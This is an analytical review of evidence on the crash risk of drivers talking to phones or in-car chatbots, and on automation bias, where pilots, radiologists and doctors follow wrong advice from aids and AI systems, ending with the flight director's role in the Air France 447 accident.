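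Other research suggests that this danger is large. *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (Bálint, Flannagan and colleagues, 2020) found that SHRP 2 drivers were doing two or more things besides driving in 11% of ordinary clips but 26% of crashes. Compared with only driving, doing two or more other things had an odds ratio of 3.72 for crashes in general and 8.48 for running into the car in front.

Young corrected the imbalance in two ways. Leaving out drivers who were doing something else while talking reduced the ratio to 1.2. Keeping them, but comparing all talkers with everyone who was not talking, reduced it to 1.4. The correction is justified, because an estimate of the risk of talking should not include the risk of reaching for a drink. It could overcorrect slightly if calls lead people to do other things, such as looking for an address the caller has asked for. But only 9 of the 22 extra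 activities before the talkers' crashes involved handling the phone.

### Removing drivers who made mistakes

Young's other correction is much harder to defend. The reviewers also recorded driving errors, such as speeding, cutting a corner or failing to yield. Young removed every clip that contained one, arguing that errors cause crashes and distort the comparison. This reduced the 1.2 to 0.94 and the 1.4 to 0.92 (0.45 to 1.7).

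Talking may cause the errors that Young's method uses to exclude crashes. Suppose a driver absorbed in a call misses a stop sign and hits another car. The method removes this crash because the driver made an error, even though it is the kind of crash we would expect distraction to cause. The crashes that remain are more likely to be ones where the driver did nothing visibly wrong.

Young argues that drivers make these errors independently of what else they are doing, and that the errors often begin before the other activity. But the database does not record when errors began, and he acknowledges that most calls must have started well before the six-second window. He also argues that talking makes drivers speed less. If so, talking affects how often drivers make errors, and by the definition of confounding that Young quotes, the analysis should not correct for errors.

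Young's evidence that errors distorted the comparison is also weak. Errors could distort it only if they were more or less common among talkers than among other drivers in ordinary driving. They were about equally common, appearing in 8.8% of ordinary clips in which drivers only drove and talked, and 8.3% of those in which they only drove. Young reports a large difference because he compares talkers' ordinary clips with other drivers' crashes, 60% of which involved an error.

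A more common way to adjust for errors is to calculate the ratio separately for clips with and without them, then combine the results. Young's counts give 1.29 for clips with errors and 0.94 for clips without. Combining these with the standard Mantel-Haenszel formula gives about 1.14, close to Young's original 1.2. The drop below 1 therefore comes from discarding the clips with errors, which leaves a result that depends on five crashes.

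The same step raises the ratio for texting from 2.2 to 4.4, so it can't just be removing a bias that inflated every figure. Young's two final estimates also changed, to 0.86 and 0.99, with a newer version of the database. His reanalysis gives good reason to reject the 2.2 for talking, but little reason to think talking prevents crashes. The 1.2 and 1.4 are better estimates, and neither rules out a substantial increase in risk.

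### The pooled figure of 0.72

Young then averaged his estimates with seven earlier ones and got 0.72 (0.60 to 0.88), which would mean drivers crash about a quarter less often while talking. The earlier estimates alone averaged 0.69, so the SHRP 2 data had little influence on the result.

Two of the earlier studies, of drivers in Toronto and Australia, originally reported that phone use roughly quadrupled the risk. They compared calls in the ten minutes before a crash with calls in the same ten minutes of an earlier day. Young points out that people who drove throughout those ten minutes on one day drove for an average of only about two of those minutes on another day. He argues that people make fewer calls when they are not driving, so the comparison period contained too few calls. After adjusting for this and for calls that people made after crashing, he estimated the relative risks at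 0.61 and 0.64. Other researchers questioned the adjustments, and Young replied.

The average does not depend on his new figures for these two studies, because the other five estimates alone give about 0.72 (0.56 to 0.91). But the average makes sense only if the original fourfold figures were wrong, since they could not sensibly be averaged with the rest.

The other estimates have weaknesses too. One, which Young co-wrote, is based on 2,037 crashes in which an airbag deployed in cars with OnStar, a built-in phone service. Its ratio of 0.62 was not adjusted for drivers' ages. *The impact of hand-held and hands-free cell phone use on driving performance* (Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues, 2013) provides three more, based on 13, 9 and 6 events, including near-crashes and milder conflicts. The last estimate also counts near-crashes. A near-crash requires a driver to swerve or brake hard in time,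 so a distracted driver who never reacts may have fewer near-crashes and more crashes.

### Comparing drivers with themselves

The AAA Foundation, the charity that published the Utah workload reports, also paid for the crash study by Owens and colleagues, who include Dingus. They compared each driver's crash with up to four clips of the same person driving in the previous three months, matched for time of day, weather, light, type of area, traffic and approximate speed. Epidemiologists call this a case-crossover design. It compares drivers only with themselves, so phoning can't look dangerous just because reckless drivers phone a lot.

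Owens and colleagues found matching clips for 566 crashes, 1,749 clips in all.

| Activity | Compared with no visible extra task | Compared with all driving without that activity |
|---|---|---|
| Talking on a hand-held phone | 1.16 (0.50–2.70) | 0.87 (0.51–1.47) |
| Texting | 2.22 (1.07–4.63) | 2.18 (1.41–3.36) |
| Handling a phone in any way | 1.83 (1.03–3.25) | 1.66 (1.16–2.38) |

The texting result shows that the method can detect a large enough danger. It also shows how much careful matching matters, since Dingus and colleagues had put the ratio for texting at 6.1 in 2016. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* (Klauer, Guo and colleagues, 2010) had reported a similar drop in a smaller study. Matching clips by driver and circumstances lowered the ratio for complex extra tasks from 3.1 to 2.1, and for moderately complex ones from 2.1 to 1.3.

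For talking, Owens and colleagues' results make a fourfold increase very unlikely, but they are about as consistent with a modest increase as with none. Among crashes in which the driver ran off the road, where the driver's own lapse probably matters most, the ratio for talking was higher, at 1.83. But its interval ran from 0.60 to 5.61, so the higher ratio may be due to chance.

Hands-free calls, which are more like talking to a car, appeared in only two crashes and 25 clips of ordinary driving. Compared with all other driving, that gives a ratio of 0.09, which taken literally would mean that hands-free calls prevent nine crashes in ten. Owens and colleagues urge a great deal of caution about the figure.

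### Attentive driving and ordinary driving

In 2019, the Virginia Tech group published an analysis of mainly mental activities, such as talking to passengers or on a hands-free phone, among 3,454 SHRP 2 drivers. Taken together, these activities increased the odds of a crash compared with driving by people who appeared alert, attentive and sober, but not compared with all driving. Hands-free calls alone showed no increase.

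Both results can be true, because drivers are ordinarily not very attentive. In about half of the ordinary clips that Young and Dingus used, the driver was doing something besides driving, such as texting or reaching for things. A conversation can therefore be safer than average driving and still be more dangerous than attentive driving. Young's table shows the same effect, with the ratio falling from 2.2 in the first row to 1.4 in the third only because the comparison group changes, while the talking drivers are the same people.

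The right comparison depends on what the driver would otherwise do. For a commuter deciding whether to ask a chatbot something or drive in silence, it is the comparison with attentive driving. A government considering a ban on in-car chatbots needs to know what people would do instead. If many would pick up their phones and type, the ban could increase crashes.

The 2019 result is also weaker evidence about phones or chatbots than it might seem, because most of the mental activity in that study was talking to passengers, who can see the road and may fall silent when driving gets difficult.

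An average over all drivers can also hide a risk to some of them. *The Effects of Cognitive Executive Load on Driving Crashes and Near-Crashes* (Sullivan, 2022), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, used SHRP 2 data to examine drivers who were doing two tasks at once while driving. When both tasks required heavy executive processing, which includes planning, switching between tasks and holding information in mind, the odds of a crash or near-crash were higher than for one such task alone. Adding a mental task to one that mainly occupied the eyes and hands did not raise the odds.

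The increase appeared only in young drivers. Sullivan had expected it in older drivers too, because executive processing can decline with age. He suggests that young drivers are vulnerable because executive processing continues to develop until about 25, and because they have less of the experience that makes much of driving automatic and frees capacity for other things. This is plausible and fits experiments in which conversation interfered with awareness of the road. But the demands Sullivan describes include texting and dialling, which also take drivers' eyes off the road, so the thesis does not isolate the effect of talking. It is better evidence that the risk differs between drivers than of the size of the risk for any of them.

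### Why the experiments look worse

If talking to a car impairs drivers as the Utah experiments found, it should cause more crashes. The crash records show little sign of this, for several possible reasons.

One explanation is that drivers compensate, for example by slowing down or waiting for a quiet moment to call, though the Utah drivers could rarely wait. Sullivan cites a 2008 review of experiments in which drivers on the phone left more room in front of them, and Young cites dozens of studies in which drivers slowed down when a spoken task became more demanding.

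Compensation probably explains part of the difference, but the case-crossover results suggest it doesn't explain all of it. Owens and colleagues matched crashes with clips in similar traffic and at a similar speed. Calling only on empty roads, or slowing down by more than a little to call, therefore lowers the ratio much less than it would in a comparison with randomly chosen clips. If these habits were hiding a large danger, the matched ratio for talking should have been well above 1, but it stayed close to 1. Drivers can also compensate badly. The ratio for handling a phone was 2.46 in free-flowing traffic and only 1.34 in heavier traffic, perhaps because drivers look away for longer when the road seems clear. And in a 2014 experiment that Sullivan describes, a task resembling conversation made people worse at monitoring their speed and judging the distance to the car in front, which they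 need to do to compensate.

Conversation may also prevent crashes by keeping people awake. Klauer and colleagues put the odds ratio for drowsiness at 38.7 using matched clips and 4.24 using randomly chosen ones. Even at the lower figure, a call would not have to keep many people awake to make up for a small distraction. The drowsy riders on the Australian test track felt more alert after talking to an assistant, which fits this idea. But staying awake can't explain much of Young's result, because he and Dingus removed clips of visibly drowsy drivers before calculating their ratios. For the same reason, their figures may make talking look worse than it is for a tired driver on a long motorway journey.

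Cameras also cannot record thought. Slides by VTTI, the Virginia Tech institute that ran the data collection, list mental distraction and mind wandering among the things researchers can identify only by eliminating other explanations. A driver who is worrying about work while looking at the road therefore counts as attentive, which makes talking look safer by comparison. Suppose that talking doubles the risk of a crash, and that a third of the apparently attentive drivers are lost in thought, which doubles their risk too. The measured risk ratio for talking would then be 1.5 instead of 2.

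Reviewers can also miss phone conversations on video. SHRP 2 recorded no sound, and according to Young, its coding manual warns that reviewers cannot reliably tell a hands-free call from singing or talking to oneself. Fitch and colleagues avoided this by combining video with the drivers' phone records. Their drivers spent 10.6% of their driving time talking on the phone. Talking was not associated with added risk on any type of phone, but handling a hand-held phone was. This is the best evidence that the null result for hands-free calls is not just due to reviewers missing them, but it comes from few events, most of which were probably not crashes.

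Calls that reviewers miss matter most for serious crashes, because there are so few of them. FenderBender's *Study hands free devices reduces crash risk* reports that Virginia Tech researchers found no hands-free use in any of 275 more serious crashes. This is weak evidence that hands-free use reduces risk, because hands-free calls appeared in only 1.4% of Owens and colleagues' ordinary clips. If the calls had no effect, about four of the 275 crashes would involve one, and reviewers could easily have missed some of those. For hand-held calls, Owens and colleagues had five moderate or severe crashes. The resulting ratio was 1.05, with an interval from 0.16 to 6.75, so it is almost no evidence either way on whether calls cause serious crashes.

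The short window could also miss a risk. In Utah, drivers' reactions remained slow for up to 27 seconds after they finished using a voice system, yet a crash ten seconds after a call would be counted as a crash without a call. Owens and colleagues tested this by widening the window to 30 seconds. The ratio for hand-held talking was then 0.77 (0.24 to 2.48), which does not support a large delayed effect but does not rule out a smaller one.

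Finally, slow reactions do harm only when there is something to react to. A driver who brakes a quarter of a second late will usually stop in time if the gap is large enough, and most journeys require no hard braking. Talking can therefore reliably slow reactions but have an effect on crashes that is too small to detect among a few dozen drivers who crashed while talking.

For these reasons, the experiments and the crash records contradict each other less than they first seem to. The crash records rule out a very large danger from talking, but most of them would not reliably show a 20% or 30% increase in crash risk, which would still matter if millions of people talked to their cars every day.

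### From phone calls to advice about driving

Two activities with the same workload score can carry different crash risks if drivers save one for quiet roads and do the other at junctions, or if one keeps them awake. Talking to a chatbot may therefore carry a different crash risk from talking on the phone, even if it is equally demanding.

The comparison is most reasonable when the driver asks a chatbot about something unrelated to the journey, but even then some conversations may distract more than others. In a 2010 simulator experiment that Sullivan cites, people drove worst and had the most collisions when a conversation required them to recall information. So a chatbot that quizzes a driver on French vocabulary may be more distracting than a friend describing a holiday.

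The comparison is much weaker when the system advises on the driving itself. Phone conversations usually have little to do with the driving, so studies of them measure almost only the effect on attention. They can't show what happens when a driver follows wrong advice about overtaking.

Drivers are also less able to choose a quiet moment for this kind of conversation. They can put off calling a friend until the road is clear, but they are most likely to ask about an unfamiliar sign, a confusing junction or a warning light when it appears. Waiting for a quiet moment may keep phone calls fairly safe, but it will not protect drivers if they ask for help mainly when driving is hard. They have even less choice with a navigation system, because it gives directions as they approach the junction.

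Future naturalistic studies would need to record the system's advice as well as the driver's actions. In the SHRP 2 data, a driver who pulled out because of spoken advice that the road was clear would look the same as one who pulled out during an unrelated conversation.

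## Experiments on people who receive wrong advice

Researchers plant errors in a system's recommendations and measure what share of the wrong ones people follow. This share is the follow rate on wrong advice.

The rate at which people follow wrong advice is hard to interpret without a no-advice baseline. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with trainee radiologists, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the software's wrong suggestion. This count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. Suppose 60% of people give a certain wrong answer after a system suggests it, and 25% give the same answer without a suggestion. The advice then accounts for about 35 of the 60 percentage points.

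Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction, such as a navigation system's direction to turn the wrong way down a one-way street. An error of omission is missing something the system did not report, such as a closed lane. Errors of omission have no follow rate because there is no advice to follow, so researchers can detect them only by checking whether people with the system miss more than people without it.

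### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick developed this kind of experiment for NASA in the 1990s. In the best-known one, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their plane passed certain points on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

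Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted the aid every time.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may do little, since these students already believed that their aid made more mistakes than it did.

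Yet the aid improved students' performance overall. Those with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. On the other 12, going by Skitka's averages, students with the aid got 5.6 right and students without it got 11.8. If every event mattered equally and people kept responding in the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it was wrong about 20% of the time. This estimate is rough because people would probably check a worse aid more often. Events in a real cockpit also differ in importance, and one wrong instruction about an engine could outweigh many useful reminders.

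Skitka then tested whether people see the contradicting evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. She asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. In 18 versions of the story, she told them how reliable each source was. They mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator had probably not checked their gauges. Choosing on paper is much easier than flying, but the result suggests that people can weigh a machine's advice sensibly when they are shown the other evidence.

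### Airline pilots

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the crew alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

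Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that pilots often wrongly remembered seeing the signs they would have expected. An operator's claim in an accident report to have checked the advice is therefore weak evidence that they did.

These simulated flights had no comparison group without the alert system. Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment that did compare equipment, in which 75% of crews with automatic problem detection shut down an engine, versus 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

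### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

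| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are large, but they don't show how often radiologists followed the wrong advice, because a radiologist who disagreed with the system could still have picked a third rating that was also wrong. Dratsch and colleagues also report no ratings made without advice, so some of the drop could come from the 12 scans being harder, though probably not most of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the comparison strong but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A system that was wrong on 30% of scans would probably also lose radiologists' trust over a few weeks.

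*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the software marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of those scans unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23% with the false mark. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it did not change. With 30 readings in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but experience seems to protect people from being misled by false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues found part of the same pattern.

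### Cancers the software missed

Experience protects less well against omissions. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed and 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged.

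For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these scans slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* goes a little too far in treating this as confirmation of automation bias. On the 14 false alarms, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the women with AI, compared with 21% without it. If they had simply been following the software, they would have cleared fewer. Both changes mean that they thought fewer women needed further tests in the second round. The AI may have made them less suspicious in general, or reading the same cases a second time may have done so. Because everyone read without AI first, the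 experiment can't separate these explanations. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports a similar shift in another set of scans with an unusually high share of cancers. With AI, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) rose by 28%, and reading time fell by 38%.

The same influence on attention can help when the software is right. The Radiological Society of North America announced an eye-tracking study (RSNA, 2025) in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. A week after publishing Taib and colleagues' results in July 2026, the journal *Radiology* published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. If radiologists look more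 closely at the areas the software marks, they will find more of the cancers there and possibly fewer elsewhere.

### Doctors and language models

A language model can produce a justification for a wrong answer, which may make the error harder to reject than a wrong number. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either correct suggestions or suggestions with serious medical errors deliberately inserted. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. The group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though every doctor had completed a 20-hour course on using AI.

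The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so the difference combines the harm of the errors with the loss of good suggestions. A doctor with no chatbot would probably have scored somewhere in between. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment on 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely. Wrong advice brought accuracy significantly below the level without advice, so the loss of good suggestions can't explain all of the harm in that experiment.

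Most of these experiments presented advice as text or as marks on an image. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, which is closer to talking to a chatbot in a car. It also reports a sign of over-reliance. The timing may matter, because a suggestion made before a doctor has formed an opinion can influence which questions they ask next.

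One study outside the laboratory found no such influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of specialists who did not. A program used to tell the two sets apart did barely better than chance, and the notes showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the specialists were not copying the chatbot wholesale. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of wrong advice, because nobody planted errors, and if specialists had followed a few of the chatbot's mistakes, the effect would hardly show up in an average over all the notes.

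### The Swedish screening trial

Experiments with planted errors show what happens when advice is wrong, but in ordinary use most advice is right. To measure the overall effect, researchers have to compare people using a real system on real cases with people working without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to screening with AI support or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

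The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, so AI support met their standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the difference, 82 cancers against 93, could easily be due to chance.

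The clearer benefit was in detection. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers than the usual method (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer appeared later (82 against 93). Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced at the next screening or later, and some may never have caused harm. In an interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues raised the second possibility because AI support had found more cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue (60 against 38). But it had also found more invasive ones (184 against 165).

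The AI did more than advise, because it also controlled how many radiologists read each mammogram. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and automatically sent those scoring 1 to 9 to one radiologist and those scoring 10 to two. In the interim data, this removed the second human check for 92% of the women in the AI group, and the total number of readings fell by 44%. The AI did not control the medical decision, because only radiologists could recall a woman for further tests.

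The radiologists also kept using their own judgment. They were told to recall every woman in the 1% with the highest risk scores unless the alarm was obviously false. The software flagged 490 women, and the radiologists recalled 189 of them (39%), of whom 136 had cancer. They rejected the other 301 flags, and the rate of false alarms was no higher than with the usual method. The students, by contrast, followed 65% of wrong instructions, but the radiologists were mostly experienced, had the image in front of them and knew that many flags would be false.

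Lång and colleagues designed the trial to use the influence that others treat as a danger. Radiologists saw the risk scores from the start, and the researchers expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. The design seems to have worked. Taib and colleagues' results can still be right, since cancers that the software misses may become harder to find even while radiologists find more cancers in total. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists know the system is safe.

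### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

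Those studies mostly used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, with a g of −0.35, based on a smaller set of 171 comparisons.

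A person and an AI working together can do worse than the better of the two alone. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor reviewing its answers fixes four of the ten errors but overrules ten correct answers. The team is then right in only 84 cases. Human review improves the result only if people fix more errors than they introduce. That is difficult when the AI is more accurate than the person, because most of its answers are right and each disagreement is more likely to be the person's mistake. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved performance when people alone were better than the AI alone, and reduced it when the AI was better.

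Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion about doctors. It also mentions that people often reject advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. People can therefore trust an AI too much in one case and too little in another.

The 0.53 is encouraging for a hospital where doctors would otherwise work alone. For a hospital that could let the AI decide, the −0.35 is also relevant. Keeping the system advisory there lowers accuracy, but may still be worthwhile if the AI's errors would be worse than the doctors'.

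Results varied widely around the averages. The AI agents could have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work in English. It also combines speed, accuracy and creativity in one scale, so an assistant that speeds up writing counts the same as one that prevents a wrong diagnosis. Crowdworkers, the people in these studies most like ordinary chatbot users, tended to benefit less than other participants.

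### Loss of skill

All of these experiments compare people at one moment, but adaptation effects take longer to appear. The best evidence for them comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can draw a box around anything on the screen that looks like a growth, and the doctor decides what to do about it.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors became worse at performing colonoscopies without AI software after their clinics introduced it. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were using the software on other patients during the same period.

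The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Hurried or tired doctors would find fewer growths with or without AI. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, he also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. He suggests that they may have behaved differently when the AI was unavailable. That would still be an adaptation effect and would harm patients just as much, but it might be easier to reverse.

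Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

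The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Allowing for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that using the software does not erode skill, or that any loss disappears once the software is removed.

The study is too imprecise to contradict Budzyń and colleagues, so the second possibility deserves more weight. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a growth after AI versus before has a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean that their detection rate fell from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large a fall as in the earlier study. Three of the six experienced doctors did better afterwards and three did worse. Inexperienced doctors would also have improved with practice over the study's roughly two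 years, which could hide a loss of skill.

The two studies also tested different situations, since Pedersen and colleagues' doctors worked without AI for a while, whereas those in the earlier study kept switching between working with and without it. A driver whose assistant stops working whenever the phone loses its signal is more like the second group. Beginners may even learn from the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than conventionally trained doctors, though the study covered only six people.

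### Whether the remedies work

Skitka tested several remedies in a second simulator experiment, in which 144 students used the fallible aid alone or in pairs. Some were told only that they could check its instructions against the gauges and map, some were told that they had to, and some were also taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes.

| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
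|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and this is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Explaining the problem reduced the follow rate from 64% to 43%. The order to check made no significant difference by itself. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction, or having a second person help watch the instruments, although that person also had arithmetic to do. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have done so, since it appeared only when the aid announced an event.

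Training therefore only partly protects people against wrong advice. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had far more training than Skitka's students, but wrong suggestions still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

Making people feel responsible is another common proposal. Mosier and colleagues told airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect, which suggests that a notice telling drivers they remain responsible will have little effect either. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors.

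Explanations have a mixed record. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI when it explained its advice, but that result averages over right and wrong advice. If an explanation makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, they will perform better when the AI is usually right but will also follow more of its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which explanations did not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. A recent test with radiologists changed 30% of an AI's ratings by one category and added heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the less experienced readers benefited more from the heatmaps, but the test included only six radiologists, two at each level of experience.

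The evidence for confidence scores is more promising but mostly indirect. In an RSNA announcement, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, but his experiment did not test this. Skitka's students chose sensibly between the computer and the gauges when they knew how reliable each was. The Swedish radiologists, who saw a risk score for every scan, rejected most of the highest-risk flags. Neither study compared people who had such numbers with people who had the same advice without them. A score would also have to be accurate, since a wrong answer with a high score could be worse than one with no score.

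Asking people to decide before they see the advice should help because they have to look at the evidence first. The Swedish trial used a weak form of this method. Radiologists read each image before turning on the software's marks, but they already knew the overall risk score. The trial had no group that saw the marks immediately, so it can't show how much the order contributed. The method also requires enough time to decide twice, which a driver who hears "turn left now" doesn't have.

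Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than trying to make people better checkers. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations did better, relative to both people alone and the better of the person and the AI, when each handled different parts of the task. The studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test the idea. The Swedish trial divided the work by having the software decide where a second radiologist was needed and the radiologists decide whom to recall. This gave the AI some control over the process, which a strictly advisory system would not have had.

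## Accidents and incidents in which a person carried out a system's advice

After a death or an injury, investigators have to work out what the system displayed, whether the person followed it, and what would have happened otherwise. This is harder than in an experiment, where the researchers know which advice is wrong because they planted it. Aviation has the best records for answering these questions, but even there the answers are sometimes uncertain.

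### The flight director on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

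The pilots still had a flight director, a pair of green bars on each pilot's main display. The bars show how far to raise or lower the nose and how far to bank to fly a selected path. The bars cannot move the controls, so once the autopilot was off, the flight director was advisory-only.

When the airspeed readings began to disagree, the autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected and would have stayed off until a pilot re-engaged them. The bars disappeared too, but they came back by themselves whenever the computers had usable readings again. The table shows when they were visible in the first minute and a half.

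| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Path that the bars indicated |
|---|---|
| 12–16 | Fly at the cruising altitude |
| 21–31 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 37–38 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 42–95 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

The aircraft was already climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute when the bars returned with that target. They were apparently indicating the climb the pilot had begun himself. Only a line of text on the display showed that they had changed from holding an altitude to climbing, and neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA thinks the pilot may have believed the bars were still helping him stay level.

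The bars returned at the 42-second mark, and the stall warning began four seconds later. He needed to lower the nose, but the bars indicated that he should raise it slightly. For the next stretch of the flight, the nose stayed close to the indicated position, on average a little above it, as one would expect if he was trying to follow the bars. The BEA considers it likely that they influenced him, but says nobody can be sure he followed them.

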